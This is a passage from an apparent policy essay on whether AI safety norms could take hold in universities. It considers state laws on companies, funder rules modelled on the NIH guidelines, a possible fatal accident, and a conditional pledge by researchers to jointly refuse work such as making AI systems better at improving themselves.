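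Duties on companies might encourage stronger norms in universities. Safety frameworks and incident reports give academics something specific to study and criticize, and Illinois's audits will create jobs for people trained to test AI systems. Departments may start teaching the standards their graduates have to follow. The spread of the NIH guidelines in biology is a partial precedent.

The laws seem more likely to let universities leave the matter to others. Many academics already look to users or companies to prevent harm, as the 2024 survey and the October 2026 letter showed. A professor can now correctly say that the state regulates dangerous models and that the department has none. The NIH guidelines spread because other funders chose to impose them on their own researchers. Unless a funder or university does the same with the new AI standards, laws on companies give academics little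 reason to change.

### An accident, a funder or a mass refusal

A norm could also emerge even if no one adopts these proposals. The most obvious trigger is a serious accident, since the Morris worm and the laboratory lapses of 2014 both led to quick official action. An AI accident that killed people would probably lead to a faster and harsher response than the break-ins of 2026 have.

The effect of a fatal accident would depend heavily on where it originated. If a company's model caused the deaths, legislators would probably tighten the rules on companies, and universities might change very little. But if investigators traced the accident to code or a model from a university laboratory, funders would have to explain why they had paid for it. Rules written in a hurry can also be poor, as the vague 2025 order on pathogen research showed.

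NSF already has instructions from Congress, so a new director could require applicants to address harm without waiting for another law. Restricting mirror life took only a footnote in a federal policy, but scientists had first agreed on exactly what nobody should make. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, so a funder that tried to write a prohibition now would have to choose between a narrow rule that missed most of the danger and a broad one that covered harmless work.

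Researchers could supply that agreement by refusing a particular kind of project together. Bengio's appeal to company staff depends on many people leaving. Universities have the same problem, because if one student turns down a project, someone else will usually take it. A refusal stops the work only if nearly everyone able to do it joins in, as they did in 1974 but not in the SDI boycott.

A conditional pledge might make a joint refusal easier. Each signer would promise to avoid a specified type of research, such as making AI systems better at improving themselves, but only once a set share of the field's leading laboratories had promised the same. That way, nobody would have to give up a grant while rivals carried on. Computer scientists have not tested this on AI research, and it would fail if companies could do the work without them. But universities train many of the people those companies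 hire, so a refusal would reach further if doctoral students signed it along with their professors.
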